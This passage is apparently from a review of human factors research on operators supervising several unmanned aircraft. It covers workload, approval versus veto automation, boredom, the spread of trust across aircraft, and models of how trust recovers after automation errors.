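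With four aircraft, the second is due for attention after 1 minute 15 seconds but has to wait until the four minutes are up. The third and fourth then wait behind it. The table gives the waits for different numbers of aircraft, ignoring switching time.

| Aircraft supervised | Share of time the operator is busy in normal running | Aircraft that have to wait | Longest wait | Total waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
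| 2 | 40% | 1 | 1 min 30 s | 1 min 30 s |
| 3 | 60% | 2 | 2 min 20 s | 4 min |
| 4 | 80% | 3 | 2 min 45 s | 7 min 30 s |
| 5 | 100% | 4 | 3 min | 12 min |

Increasing the number of aircraft from two to five doubles the longest wait but multiplies the total waiting time by eight. During these waits, the aircraft can no longer safely be left alone.

The example makes two optimistic assumptions. The first is that the operator notices the failure at once. A silent failure just after a visit could go unnoticed for four minutes, until the next visit. The second is that the other aircraft keep working. Crandall and colleagues also assume that the vehicles are independent, but icing or a fault at a ground antenna could affect the whole group. If all five aircraft failed together and each took four minutes, the last would wait 16 minutes for the operator's attention.

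Averages such as neglect time cannot represent a bad 15 minutes like this. Crandall and colleagues therefore modelled how each vehicle's condition changes with and without attention, how long the operator takes to switch, and which vehicle the operator picks next. They fitted the model to data from a simulated search and rescue mission and used it to predict the effect of changing the interface or the vehicles' autonomy. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) also turned fan-out into a dynamic model that predicts workload during supervision.

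### Capacity in past simulations

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared the most vehicles that one person had controlled effectively in each of a set of earlier simulations. All the simulations automated basic flying. Operators managed one aircraft with no further help, and two with either an autopilot for navigation or automatic alerts. They managed four or five when software also helped with navigation and proposed decisions for them to approve. They managed eight to twelve only when software handled navigation or could act on a decision without waiting for approval.

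These figures are a poor basis for staffing a control station. The highest number, twelve, came from Tomahawk missiles, which fly one way and leave little time for anyone to intervene. The reviewers assigned the levels of automation themselves, after the fact, and in most studies "effective" control meant that expert observers had found the performance acceptable. In a model the reviewers cite that counts the cost of fuel, missed targets and delays, the best number per operator is between two and four, and performance becomes much worse beyond about five.

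### Approval or veto

Automation that proposes a decision can wait for the operator's consent, or it can go ahead unless the operator vetoes it. Requiring consent keeps the operator involved but adds work. If each aircraft needs a decision every minute and each approval takes ten seconds, six aircraft would fill the operator's time.

In 2002 Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared these arrangements with manual control in a simulation of up to four aircraft. According to Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, the consent version produced the best performance, situation awareness ratings and trust. Higher levels of automation made performance worse. When the automation was less reliable, trust fell as the number of aircraft grew, but trust was higher when the operator took an active part in planning.

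Requiring operators' consent does not guarantee a careful check, however. In Dunlap's work on armed unmanned aircraft, operators became used to accepting proposals that were usually right, and they attacked more non-targets under higher levels of automation. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues also cite experiments in which performance under consent dropped sharply as workload rose, and one in which a veto arrangement helped operators schedule tasks for several aircraft. The advantage of consent therefore depends on operators having time to think before they approve.

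Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, tested four arrangements with four simulated aircraft. Participants watched the camera views while software agents on the aircraft photographed soldiers and other objects. The goal was to label each one as friendly, neutral or enemy, then choose a route without enemies for a convoy. Each participant flew one five-minute mission under each arrangement:

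- **Manual.** The agent took the photograph and the participant chose the label.
- **Advice.** The agent also suggested a label, which the participant could follow or ignore.
- **Consent.** The agent filled in the label and the participant confirmed or changed it.
- **Veto.** The agent labelled the photograph and moved it to a list of solved cases, where the participant could review it.

The agents missed two targets in every mission. They also mislabelled two others, except in the manual condition. Participants knew that the agents would be right about 90 per cent of the time.

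| Measure | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Participants who chose the wrong route, out of 41 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Consent and veto were both better than manual control and advice for accuracy, workload and stress, and did not differ significantly from each other. But participants left more wrong labels uncorrected as the agents did more. Under veto, they left the most wrong labels uncorrected and found the fewest missed targets. These failures did not show in overall accuracy because the agents were usually right, so someone who accepted every label would have scored well while missing every labelling error.

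The design of the veto condition made this result more likely, because the agent had already filed its mistakes under "solved" and nothing prompted the participant to open them. This design also gives the participant less control than a veto with a time limit, because the agent acts first and the participant can only correct it later. The route choices show the same pattern as the label corrections, but with only four wrong choices against two, they are weak evidence.

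Trust ratings did not differ significantly among the four conditions (*p* = 0.26). Rebensky and colleagues also measured distrust by counting the photographs that participants took themselves. Participants took the most in the advice and consent conditions, where they also found the most missed targets. A good supervisor should take a photograph that an agent has failed to take, so the count partly measures successful checking. The researchers also excluded six people whose trust scores or photograph counts were far from the average, which removed some of the variation they were looking for. Still, as with the alerts that Jackson and colleagues tested, participants' behaviour differed between conditions even though their trust ratings were similar.

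### Different levels for different tasks

An operator supervising several aircraft usually has several automated tasks. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, summarise a series of experiments for the US Air Force in which participants assigned new imaging jobs to aircraft and then rerouted the aircraft to do them. In the earliest experiment, participants took longer to plan routes when automation did more of the work, because they spent time checking an aid that was sometimes wrong.

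Later experiments varied the level of automation separately for the two tasks. Participants finished both tasks faster when the levels were similar than when only one task was highly automated. In 2011, Calhoun and colleagues used the term "automation-level transference" for the effect of one task's automation level on performance of another. High automation of assignment and routing also improved work on the images, presumably because it left people more time for them. Under a heavier workload, participants again did worse when the levels differed, and some acted on a false belief about what the automation was set to do.

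Some participants also grew complacent when routing was highly automated, and missed an incorrect route after a series of correct ones. When routing was unreliable, people performed better with the lower level of automation, which made them do more of the selection themselves. This supports the trade-off hypothesis that more automation does more harm when it fails, although the summary gives no figures for the size of the effect.

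One response is to let the level of automation change with the operator's needs. Ruff and Calhoun describe trials in which software raised the level when performance fell and lowered it when performance improved. Participants did better on the image task but tended to stay at a high level because automation kept their scores up. The researchers then made it easier for the level to drop, but with 24 participants, performance did not differ significantly from that of a group whose level changed on a timer. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from changing the level at all.

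A 2022 experiment at Wright State University directly tested the trade-off hypothesis, which predicts that failures do more harm at higher degrees of automation. Participants supervised several unmanned vehicles in the RESCHU simulator with low, medium and high degrees of automation. One group experienced failures and the other had only routine operation. Both the degree of automation and the failures affected performance, but failures did not do significantly more harm at higher degrees. Detecting an interaction like this usually takes more participants than detecting either effect alone, so the result casts some doubt on the hypothesis in this setting but does not refute it.

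### What experts would hand over

In *Operator Workload and Task Allocation in m:N Operational Architectures*, a study by NASA and several universities, Zhang, Chen and colleagues asked ten people with 10 to 800 hours of drone experience which parts of a package-delivery operation they would want automated. Each participant watched one set of videos of the operation with six drones and another with twelve. For each of five stages, from planning to the return flight, they marked their preference for a person or automation on a scale from 0 to 100.

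The experts preferred automation for every stage except delivery, where their preference was not clearly different from neutral. Trust predicted how strongly they preferred automation during departure, delivery and return. Workload and confidence in their own ability did not predict their preference at any stage.

The finding about workload is weak because doubling the number of drones did not significantly change workload (*p* = 0.061), so the study could hardly show whether workload affects the choice. Watching a video may not convey how hard the work is, and six drones may already have seemed too many; one expert put the limit at four. The evidence on trust also has problems. Each regression treated 20 responses, two from each expert, as though they came from 20 people. Of the 15 tests of individual predictors, only the one for trust during departure (*p* = 0.001) would remain significant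 after a standard correction for multiple tests.

Among the Army aviators in the experiment by Ranes and colleagues, trust ratings did not predict how much they used automation. This is compatible with the NASA result, because that study recorded what experts said they would prefer when they had no other tasks. An expert who prefers to inspect every landing site by hand may not prefer it while also supervising eleven other drones.

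### Too much work

*Overload and automation-dependence in a multi-UAS simulation* (Lin, Matthews and colleagues, 2019) examined how busy operators use automation by having 101 students supervise four simulated aircraft for an hour. The most important tasks were counting the diamonds among other green shapes in one kind of image and deciding whether software had correctly marked the enemy tanks in another. Enemy tanks differed only slightly from friendly ones. For both tasks, software recommended an answer that was right 80 per cent of the time. Some students had six tasks a minute in total and others had fourteen, but both groups were given the same number of images.

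The busier students reported higher workload (57 against 46 on a scale of 100) and were less accurate on the images (77 against 81 per cent). They also left about twice as many images unopened, an average of 8.4 against 3.9, so most of the drop in performance came from work they didn't get to.

Busy students accepted fewer of the software's recommendations on the tank images, although Lin and colleagues had expected them to accept more to save effort. Conscientious students were especially likely to override the software when they were busy, apparently because they wanted to take charge. On the easier counting task, workload barely affected how many recommendations students accepted.

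The experiment also compared consent with veto. Students under veto accepted slightly more recommendations (76 per cent, against 73 per cent under consent) and left more images unopened, but did not report lower workload. Under veto, an unopened image still received the software's answer when time ran out, so leaving it unopened was a less serious lapse than under consent.

### Too little work

The same group then slowed the simulation to about two tasks a minute and ran it for two hours. After an hour of training, 131 students supervised four aircraft and checked 60 images of each kind. The recommendations were right 86.7 per cent of the time for 67 students and 60 per cent of the time for the other 64. Students had to approve or change each recommendation within 30 seconds for the shapes and 20 seconds for the tanks.

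Average workload was below the middle of the scale, at 32 with the more reliable software and 40 with the less reliable. But the students' sense of engagement, which combines energy, motivation and alertness, dropped by 1.3 standard deviations.

The table shows how accuracy changed from the opening 15 minutes, in standard deviations. Bold figures are changes larger than chance would readily explain.

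| Task and software reliability | 15–30 min | 30–45 min | 45–60 min | 60–75 min | 75–90 min | 90–105 min | 105–120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks, 86.7% | **−0.79** | −0.01 | −0.09 | **−0.47** | **−1.02** | −0.37 | 0.12 |
| Tanks, 60% | −0.29 | 0.05 | **−0.62** | **−0.53** | **−1.04** | **−1.99** | 0.17 |
| Shapes, 86.7% | **−0.49** | **0.37** | **−0.81** | −0.07 | 0.20 | 0.18 | **0.28** |
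| Shapes, 60% | **−0.95** | −0.28 | **−1.05** | **−0.40** | −0.10 | **−0.39** | 0.11 |

Accuracy on the tank images declined for about an hour in the second half of the session, and the decline was longer and deeper with unreliable software. The researchers interpret this as a vigilance decrement, although it began later than the 20 to 30 minutes typical of laboratory tasks. They suggest that even light work slowly used up the students' capacity for attention. Accuracy recovered in the last 15 minutes. Students could see on the map that the aircraft were nearing the end of their routes, and may have made a final effort.

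Some of the changes in accuracy were probably not caused by tiredness. In both groups, accuracy on the shapes dipped at 15–30 minutes and again at 45–60 minutes, and accuracy on the tanks dropped by almost the same amount at 75–90 minutes. This would happen if the images in those periods were harder. Each period contained only seven to nine images of each kind, and the software's reliability also varied a little between periods. The best evidence that unreliable software makes the decline worse is therefore the large gap between the groups at 90–105 minutes. Giving different students the images in different orders would separate the effects of tiredness from those of image difficulty.

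Unreliable software did not make students leave more images unopened, but the number rose in both groups after 45 minutes. Students who felt more distressed left more images unopened. Personality traits did not predict performance, so the results do not support choosing operators by personality test.

### Why tired students accepted fewer recommendations

In the two-hour experiment, students accepted fewer recommendations on the tank images as time went on, especially when the software was unreliable. They went from accepting more recommendations than its accuracy justified to accepting fewer than it justified. Acceptance on the shapes showed no clear trend. If tired people lower their standards to save effort, as one theory of fatigue holds, the students should have relied more on the automation over time.

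The researchers suggest that judging a recommendation is itself a task, and that tired students dropped it by ignoring the software. Students with the less reliable software may also have ignored it because they had learned how often it was wrong. That explains less of the other group's behavior, since their software was right almost seven times in eight.

Dependence was measured as agreement with the software, which may also help explain the decline. A tired person who judges images badly will agree less often with software that is usually right, even if their trust in it has not changed. If students judged the tanks without looking at the recommendation, and their own accuracy dropped from 90 to 70 per cent, their agreement would drop from 79 to 65 per cent with the 86.7 per cent reliable software and from 58 to 54 per cent with the 60 per cent reliable software. In the experiment the decline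 was steeper with the less reliable software, so errors of this kind cannot be the whole explanation.

Students thus accepted fewer recommendations on the hard task both when they were overloaded and when they were bored. This is a problem for any theory that people use automation to save effort. But a person who has opened an image already has to make a judgement, so accepting a recommendation at that point saves little effort. An operator who never checks the engine readings saves much more, and neither experiment measured that kind of reliance.

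### Four hours with almost nothing to do

Even two tasks a minute is busy compared with some real flights. *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) tested people for four hours in a simulation that needed their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Software scheduled the vehicles, sometimes imperfectly.

Participants were distracted for almost half the time and became less able to keep their attention on the task over the session. The best performer paid attention for most of the session. The second best, who scored only 1 per cent lower, was distracted for nearly a third of it but returned to the task at regular intervals. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. Cummings and colleagues conclude that people can manage distraction by switching attention efficiently.

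This fits the idea that an operator should look only as often as the risk justifies. However, the pattern among five good performers may not be one that anyone could learn, and people who switched at the wrong moments would not be among the five. The overall score also rewarded helping the software with its schedule. Periodic checks are enough for a schedule that can wait ten minutes but may come too late for an aircraft that is losing height.

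In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (2012), Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues gave each participant one four-hour session with alerts to draw them back to the task and one without. The alerts seemed useful for people who were distracted for long periods but unsuitable for those who could sustain their attention unaided.

### Whether overload or boredom is the greater threat

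The evidence that overload makes people miss failures is stronger. Busy people caught fewer failures in the three-display experiment and in the Illinois flights with imperfect alerts. Busy students supervising several aircraft left twice as many images unopened. Overload also does harm after the operator notices a failure, because the other aircraft have to wait.

Boredom lowered engagement more than it lowered performance. Accuracy recovered at the end of the two-hour session, which suggests that bored students could still do the task when they had a reason to try. But both boredom simulations alerted the operator to work, with an image in a queue or a request for input. When an altitude reading freezes, there is no alert, and the operator has to check it without being prompted. Boredom could be much more dangerous in such failures than the experiments suggest.

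Overload is therefore likely to be the greater threat when aircraft need frequent decisions, or when one fault affects several aircraft and sets off alarms. Boredom is likely to matter more on long flights with few decisions, if failures set off no alarms and little on the displays draws the operator's attention. Unreliable automation seems to worsen the effect of long, quiet work, at least when the task requires fine visual judgement.

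An operator can experience both boredom and overload in the same flight. One who copes easily with five aircraft during hours of quiet cruising may get bored, notice a failure late, and then have five aircraft that all need attention. No simulation described here tested that sequence. A useful experiment would introduce the same silent failure after ten minutes and after three hours, with two aircraft and with five, and record how long the operator took to notice it and how long the other aircraft then waited for attention.

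## Whether one aircraft's error lowers trust in the others

Suppose an operator is supervising four aircraft and one of them mistakes a farm truck for an enemy vehicle. The operator might trust only that aircraft less, which researchers call component-specific trust, or might judge all four as one system and trust them all less, which they call system-wide trust. Foroughi and colleagues inferred system-wide trust from how evenly people looked at three displays of unequal reliability. Other experiments test for it more directly by measuring whether a faulty aid or aircraft lowers trust in a good one beside it, a loss known as the pull-down effect, or contagion.

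The invented trust ratings below, out of 100, show what an experiment has to compare.

| Way of judging | Faulty aircraft | Good aircraft flying with it | Good aircraft in a faultless group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each aircraft separately | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Partial pull-down | 40 | 65 | 80 |
| The system as a whole | 65 | 65 | 80 |

The difference between the last two columns is the amount by which one aircraft's error lowers trust in the others. In the middle row, the operator can clearly tell the faulty aircraft from the good ones but still trusts the good ones less than their reliability warrants.

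### Experiments with gauges

Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people do a tracking task that simulated flying an unmanned aircraft while they monitored two gauges, each with its own automated aid. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, report that the aids were 75, 85 or 100 per cent reliable and that their errors were false alarms. Participants seemed to form a single estimate of the system's reliability from their experience of both aids, and depended less on a good aid when the other was poor.

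With only two gauges, the faulty aid is half the system, so judging the two aids together is not much of a simplification. Rice and Geels (2010) therefore used four gauges, three of them with perfect aids. They also dropped the tracking task and had the faulty aid miss problems instead of raising false alarms. The pull-down effect still appeared. Telling participants about the aids and giving them feedback improved their overall performance, but they still depended on the aids largely as a single group. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, got much the same result with four gauges and aids that were 70 or 100 per cent reliable.

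*Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) describes an experiment with eight gauges, each with an aid. Seven of the aids were perfect and one was 70 per cent reliable, and the unreliable aid again lowered trust in the others. If people averaged the reliability of all the aids, this effect should have been very small, because the average was over 96 per cent, compared with 87.5 per cent when one perfect aid is paired with one that is 75 per cent reliable. One unreliable aid therefore seems to lower trust more than averaging would predict.

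Rice and colleagues also looked for the effect in imagined situations. They asked 94 people online to picture a four-hour flight, and told some of them that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. Those people reported less trust in the masks and in other devices, such as the autopilot and landing gear. A second study, in which 120 people imagined a rental car with a faulty fuel warning light, gave a similar result. The mask failure accounted for 37 per cent of the variation between people in average trust, but that average included the masks, so the effect on the other devices was probably smaller.

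Of about a dozen personal characteristics, only negative feelings about failing automation predicted the measured loss of trust in the other devices. The researchers calculated this loss by subtracting each person's rating from the average of a separate group that had imagined no failure. Because every rating was subtracted from the same number, the analysis shows only who had low trust after the failure, and some of those people may have had low trust to begin with.

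### Simulations with several aircraft

Shaw's report to the US Air Force, *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (2022), describes a test in which 161 students supervised four simulated aircraft. Software on each aircraft labelled vehicles as friendly or enemy, and the student could accept the label or first look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds. The labels from three aircraft were always right. The fourth aircraft's labels were right 70 per cent of the time for some students and always right for the rest.

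Students who received no information about accuracy trusted and checked all four aircraft about equally, even when one was faulty. Other students learned each aircraft's accuracy beforehand and received feedback after every response. Compared with the first group, their trust ratings matched the aircraft's reliability better, but their identifications were only slightly more accurate.

Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) report in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* that, even with such information, participants rated the other aircraft as less trustworthy and checked the software's labels more often when one of the four was inaccurate. This is compatible with the better-matched ratings in Shaw's report. Informed participants may have trusted the faulty aircraft least and still trusted the good ones less than they would have in a group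 without faults, as in the middle row of the table.

In a master's thesis, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, Jackson (2026) found that a low-reliability drone reduced participants' trust in a perfectly reliable one and their use of it. Participants monitored two drones flying to their destinations while also managing an automated collision-avoidance aid. The experiment compared drone reliabilities of 60 and 90 per cent, with errors that were either mostly false alarms or mostly misses.

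### Fighter pilots and unmanned wingmen

Joseph Lyons and colleagues at the US Air Force and two contractors did not find that one aircraft's error lowered experienced pilots' trust in the others. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, reports that 13 active and retired fighter pilots flew six scenarios in an immersive cockpit simulator. In each scenario, they monitored four unmanned wingmen, reported any unusual behaviour and chose one wingman to strike a ground target.

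*The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, a set of 2023 conference slides by Mator and Piper, describes the procedure in more detail. Two scenarios had no errors. In the other four, one aircraft fell behind in the formation and then corrected itself. If the pilot did not report this within 20 seconds, an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. After each scenario, the pilots identified any aircraft that had made an error and rated the error's severity. They also rated their trust in the aircraft and how mentally demanding each was to use, on seven-point scales. Interviewers later asked the pilots whether they would trust an aircraft of the same type, or of a different type, on a similar mission.

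Each pilot observed four faulty aircraft, twelve good ones flying with a faulty one, and eight good ones in faultless groups. Pilots did not trust the good aircraft significantly less when one in the group was faulty. They reported a higher workload for the faulty aircraft, which is unsurprising, since they had to notice and report its error. They also reported a lower workload for aircraft they trusted more, but as in the Beijing experiment, this does not show that trust reduced the workload.

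The pilots' choice of aircraft for the strike was meant to measure trust through behaviour, but it is a poor test of whether one aircraft's error lowers trust in the others. A pilot who has to choose one of four aircraft will pick the one they trust most, even if they now trust all four less. Letting pilots call off the strike or carry it out themselves would have revealed a general loss of trust.

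### Why the pilots' results differ

The simplest explanation is that the study was too small. With 13 pilots, a basic comparison of each pilot's trust in the two groups of good aircraft has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a pull-down only if the pull-down is at least about 0.85 standard deviations of the differences between each pilot's two scores. It would detect a pull-down of 0.4 standard deviations only about one time in four. Repeated ratings make each pilot's average more precise but don't increase the number of pilots. Lyons told Dolan that the sample was small and that the finding needed replication. The result makes a very large pull-down unlikely in that simulator, but a modest one is still quite possible.

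The pilots also knew which aircraft had made the error, because they saw it or heard about it within seconds. The uninformed students in Shaw's experiment had to work this out from photographs shown briefly and remember which aircraft each had come from. Some may have rated all four aircraft alike because they didn't know which one was faulty. Their ratings would then match those produced by system-wide trust, even if they didn't blame good aircraft for a bad one's mistakes. But this can't explain all of the drop in trust in the good aircraft, because Walliser and colleagues found such a drop among people who had performance information.

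The errors also differed. An aircraft that is right 70 per cent of the time is wrong about three targets in ten, whereas the pilots saw one brief lapse in each faulty scenario. Tunstall and colleagues found that false alarms caused more contagion than misses, but falling behind in a formation is neither. Falling behind may also be weaker evidence about the other aircraft, because a slow wingman could have an engine problem of its own, while a wrong label may point to a flaw in software that all the aircraft share.

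If the aircraft do share a flaw, losing some trust in all of them is reasonable. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new software version is poor, with an error rate of 20 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance that it is good, with an error rate of 1 per cent. Before the flight, the operator should expect any aircraft to be wrong 2.9 per cent of the time. If one aircraft then gets its first target wrong, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the version is poor to

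(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.69.

The expected error rate for every aircraft with that software is now about 14 per cent. If the next 20 labels, all from other aircraft, are correct, the expected rate falls to under 2 per cent. If the first aircraft keeps making mistakes while the others make none, the operator should conclude that they don't share the fault. Trusting the other aircraft less after one error may therefore be good judgement, but it is harder to defend after a long run in which only one aircraft fails. Experiments that report a single trust rating at the end can't show whether participants adjusted their trust in this way.

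Dolan attributes the pilots' result to their expertise. This is plausible, since fighter pilots are practiced at judging individual wingmen, but the study had no novices for comparison. The pilots differed from the students in experience, but they also used a different simulator and saw different errors. Putting students through the same six scenarios would be a much better test of expertise.

Lyons and colleagues also tested whether making the aircraft seem different would keep one aircraft's error from lowering trust in the others. In some scenarios all four had the same type name, either "SNAKE" or "LION", and in others there were two of each, with suggested differences in capability. This had no significant effect on the pilots' trust. Lyons suggested that the task may not have given them enough reason to care about the difference. But the error had not detectably lowered trust in the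 other aircraft, so there was no detectable effect for the names to reduce. The imagined flight suggests that even obvious differences may not be enough, since people who heard about faulty oxygen masks also lost trust in the landing gear. But passengers might reasonably take faulty masks as a sign of how well the airline maintains its aircraft.

The same question arises with cars. Lopez (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, asks whether a driver whose adaptive cruise control fails will also lose trust in the car's other automated functions. The driver may not know which functions share a sensor or a computer. Showing operators what their aircraft have in common could be more useful than giving the aircraft different names, because operators would then know when an error in one is evidence about the others.

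### Trust passed between operators

An operator can also lose trust in an aircraft because a colleague has seen it fail. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, developed a mathematical model of trust that includes both a person's own experience of a machine and what they learn from a teammate. In a test with 15 pairs of people who searched for targets with two drones, the model predicted trust significantly better than a baseline model.

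*Trust Propagation in Multi-Operator Multi-Autonomy (MOMA) Teams* (2025) tested whether people are more influenced by a friend than by a stranger. Sixty-four participants, paired with either a friend or a stranger, completed 15 sessions of a simulated threat-detection task with two drones of varying reliability. They rated both the drones they had used and those they knew only indirectly. Trust in the drones passed between partners in both groups, and the amount did not differ significantly. Friends trusted each other much more than strangers did, but this apparently did not make them more willing to adopt each other's view of a drone.

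The comparison involves only 32 pairs. If half were friends, an analysis by pair would reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, so friendship could still have a moderate effect. The finding that trust passes between people is better supported, and it is relevant to shift changes. An incoming crew could benefit from hearing that one aircraft's camera software has been unreliable. But in Sibley and colleagues' experiment with near-perfect automation, people who overlooked the automation's errors came to trust it more. Such an operator would pass on a favourable opinion, and the next crew couldn't tell that it was based on a missed error.

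### Trust in swarms

A swarm may contain hundreds of robots that coordinate by responding to their nearest neighbours. An operator can't follow each one, so has little choice but to judge the swarm as a whole. In *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2024) ran an online study in which participants saw swarms with different proportions of degraded members. The more members were degraded, the less willing participants were to rely on the swarm, even after the researchers adjusted for how many targets it found. They also thought more degraded swarms were worse at finding targets and exploring the terrain.

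Capiola and colleagues take this as support for system-wide trust. But participants judged the whole swarm, so the result can't show whether they trusted its healthy members less. The participants' caution may also have been justified, because a swarm that has lost half its members may still find as many targets but have fewer robots to spare if something else goes wrong.

When people could steer the swarm, the effect was less clear. In *Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions, Reliance Intentions, and Reliance Behaviors*, Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues had 23 people supervise a simulated swarm of 256 robots. One minute into each three-minute trial, between 5 and 50 per cent of the robots became degraded, and participants could then change the swarm's direction once. Average willingness to rely on the swarm was 3.60 out of 5 with 5 per cent degraded and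 3.22 with 50 per cent, but the differences among the six levels were not statistically significant. The pandemic had cut recruitment short, and the researchers calculated that their sample was too small to reliably detect an effect of the size they observed.

Participants stepped in after an average of 33 seconds when 5 per cent of the robots were degraded and after 14 seconds when half were. The times varied so much that this difference could be due to chance, and they were unrelated to participants' stated willingness to rely on the swarm. Capiola and colleagues recommend that displays show both how well a swarm is performing and how healthy it is, so that operators neither abandon a damaged swarm that still works nor keep trusting one that is failing.

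## How trust falls and recovers after an error

In many trust experiments, operators give only one rating after each flight or trial, so researchers can't distinguish an operator who trusted the automation throughout from one who lost trust after an early error and slowly regained it. In other studies, operators rate their trust throughout the work, so researchers can follow it as it falls and recovers. In most of these studies, any recovery comes from further experience with the automation, not from an apology or explanation.

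### A fault in a simulated juice plant

In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray had people operate a simulated plant that pasteurised orange juice, partly by automatic control and partly by hand. According to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023), participants completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each one. In some trials a fault made a control deliver something other than what the operator had set. Lee and Moray also recorded the plant's efficiency (output divided by input).

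Trust fell when a fault occurred and recovered gradually. In a doctoral thesis, Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that the effects of both brief and continuous faults were spread over several trials. Lee and Moray described this pattern with an equation that predicts trust in one trial from events in that trial and the one before. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give its coefficients. With small products rounded, it is

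T(t) = 0.57 T(t−1) − 0.74 F(t) + 0.30 F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1).

- **T** is trust. T(t) is the rating after the present trial and T(t−1) the rating after the previous one. The coefficient of 0.57 means that a little over half of any gain or loss carries over to the next trial.
- **F** is the size of the fault, from 0 for no fault to 4 for an average error of 35 per cent. Each step lowers trust by 0.74 at once. The positive term for the previous trial's fault cancels part of the loss that carries over.
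- **P** is efficiency as a percentage. Ten extra points raise trust by 0.62 at once, and the negative term for the previous trial cancels a little of the gain that carries over.

Lee and Moray tried adding terms for earlier trials, but these did not improve the fit. Older events still affect trust a little, because each rating carries over part of the previous one. After five trials, about 6 per cent of a change in trust remains.

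The table applies the equation to a fault of size 2 (a 20 per cent error) in a plant that has been running at 80 per cent efficiency. In the last column, the fault also cuts efficiency to 60 per cent for two trials. The operator then finds a way to work around the fault, and efficiency rises to 70 per cent in the third trial and 80 per cent from the fourth.

| Trial | Fault lasts one trial | Fault persists, efficiency unchanged | Fault persists, efficiency falls and recovers |
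|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 8.9 | 7.4 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 9.0 | 7.2 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 9.0 | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 9.1 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 7.1 | 7.0 |

After a brief fault, most of the lost trust returns in the next trial and the rest over several more. If the fault persists, trust can recover only if efficiency improves. In the last column, efficiency returns to its old level by the fourth trial, but only about two-fifths of the lost trust returns. The operator may have restored efficiency by taking over from the faulty control, in which case the partial recovery of trust is due more to the operator's skill than to the automation.

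The equation summarises the results of one experiment without explaining them. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that Lee and Moray gave no reason why trust should be a simple weighted sum, and that using the equation elsewhere requires comparable measures of faults and efficiency. The equation can also predict impossible ratings, such as an eventual trust rating of 11.4 out of 10 for a faultless plant at 100 per cent efficiency.

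Raeth and Reising adapted the equation to combat flying by adding a measure of danger and a longer memory for past events. In a simulated mission with seven faults, their version predicted that trust would fall to 14 per cent of its maximum for inexperienced pilots and 19 per cent for experienced ones, but that the inexperienced pilots would return to 90 per cent about 17 minutes sooner. These figures are calculated values, not ratings from pilots, and the two groups differ because Raeth and Reising assumed that inexperienced pilots react more strongly to recent events.

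### Trust ratings in drone surveillance

*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) uses data from an experiment that more closely resembled work with unmanned aircraft. Thirty-nine people steered four simulated drones with a joystick and looked for threats in the drones' images, using two displays that they could see only one at a time. Software that was 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable warned them of possible threats. Each person completed 100 trials in about an hour and rated their trust after every trial.

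For most participants, a detection failure affected trust more than a success did. Trust varied most in the early trials and then settled. Guo and Yang suggest that a first failure can lower trust substantially, while a failure after long experience may not. The method could also explain some of the settling, since people who rate the same software a hundred times may start repeating their last answer.

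A second experiment, reported in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), used a memory test instead of drones. Each of the 75 participants completed 40 trials in which they tried to recognise an image they had seen earlier. They answered alone, then saw an automated recommendation and gave a final answer. The automation's failures again affected trust more than its successes. Trust fell more after a failure if the person's final answer was wrong, and rose more after a success if their first answer had been wrong.

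How far an operator's trust falls depends on more than the automation's error. If software on an unmanned aircraft proposes a route into a hillside, an operator who spots the mistake in time may lose less trust than one who accepts the route and loses the aircraft. The software is equally bad in both cases, so both operators have equal reason to check its next route.

### Trust as a running count

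Guo and Yang propose a model in which people keep something like a running count of the automation's successes and failures. The model represents trust as a Beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Predicted trust is the average of the distribution:

trust = α ÷ (α + β).

Each success adds a fixed weight to α, and each failure adds a different weight to β. The starting values of α and β represent the person's attitude before any experience with the automation. Both weights and both starting values can differ from person to person.

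Suppose an operator starts with α = 8 and β = 2, so that trust is 0.80. A success has a weight of 1 and a failure a weight of 3.

| Event | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
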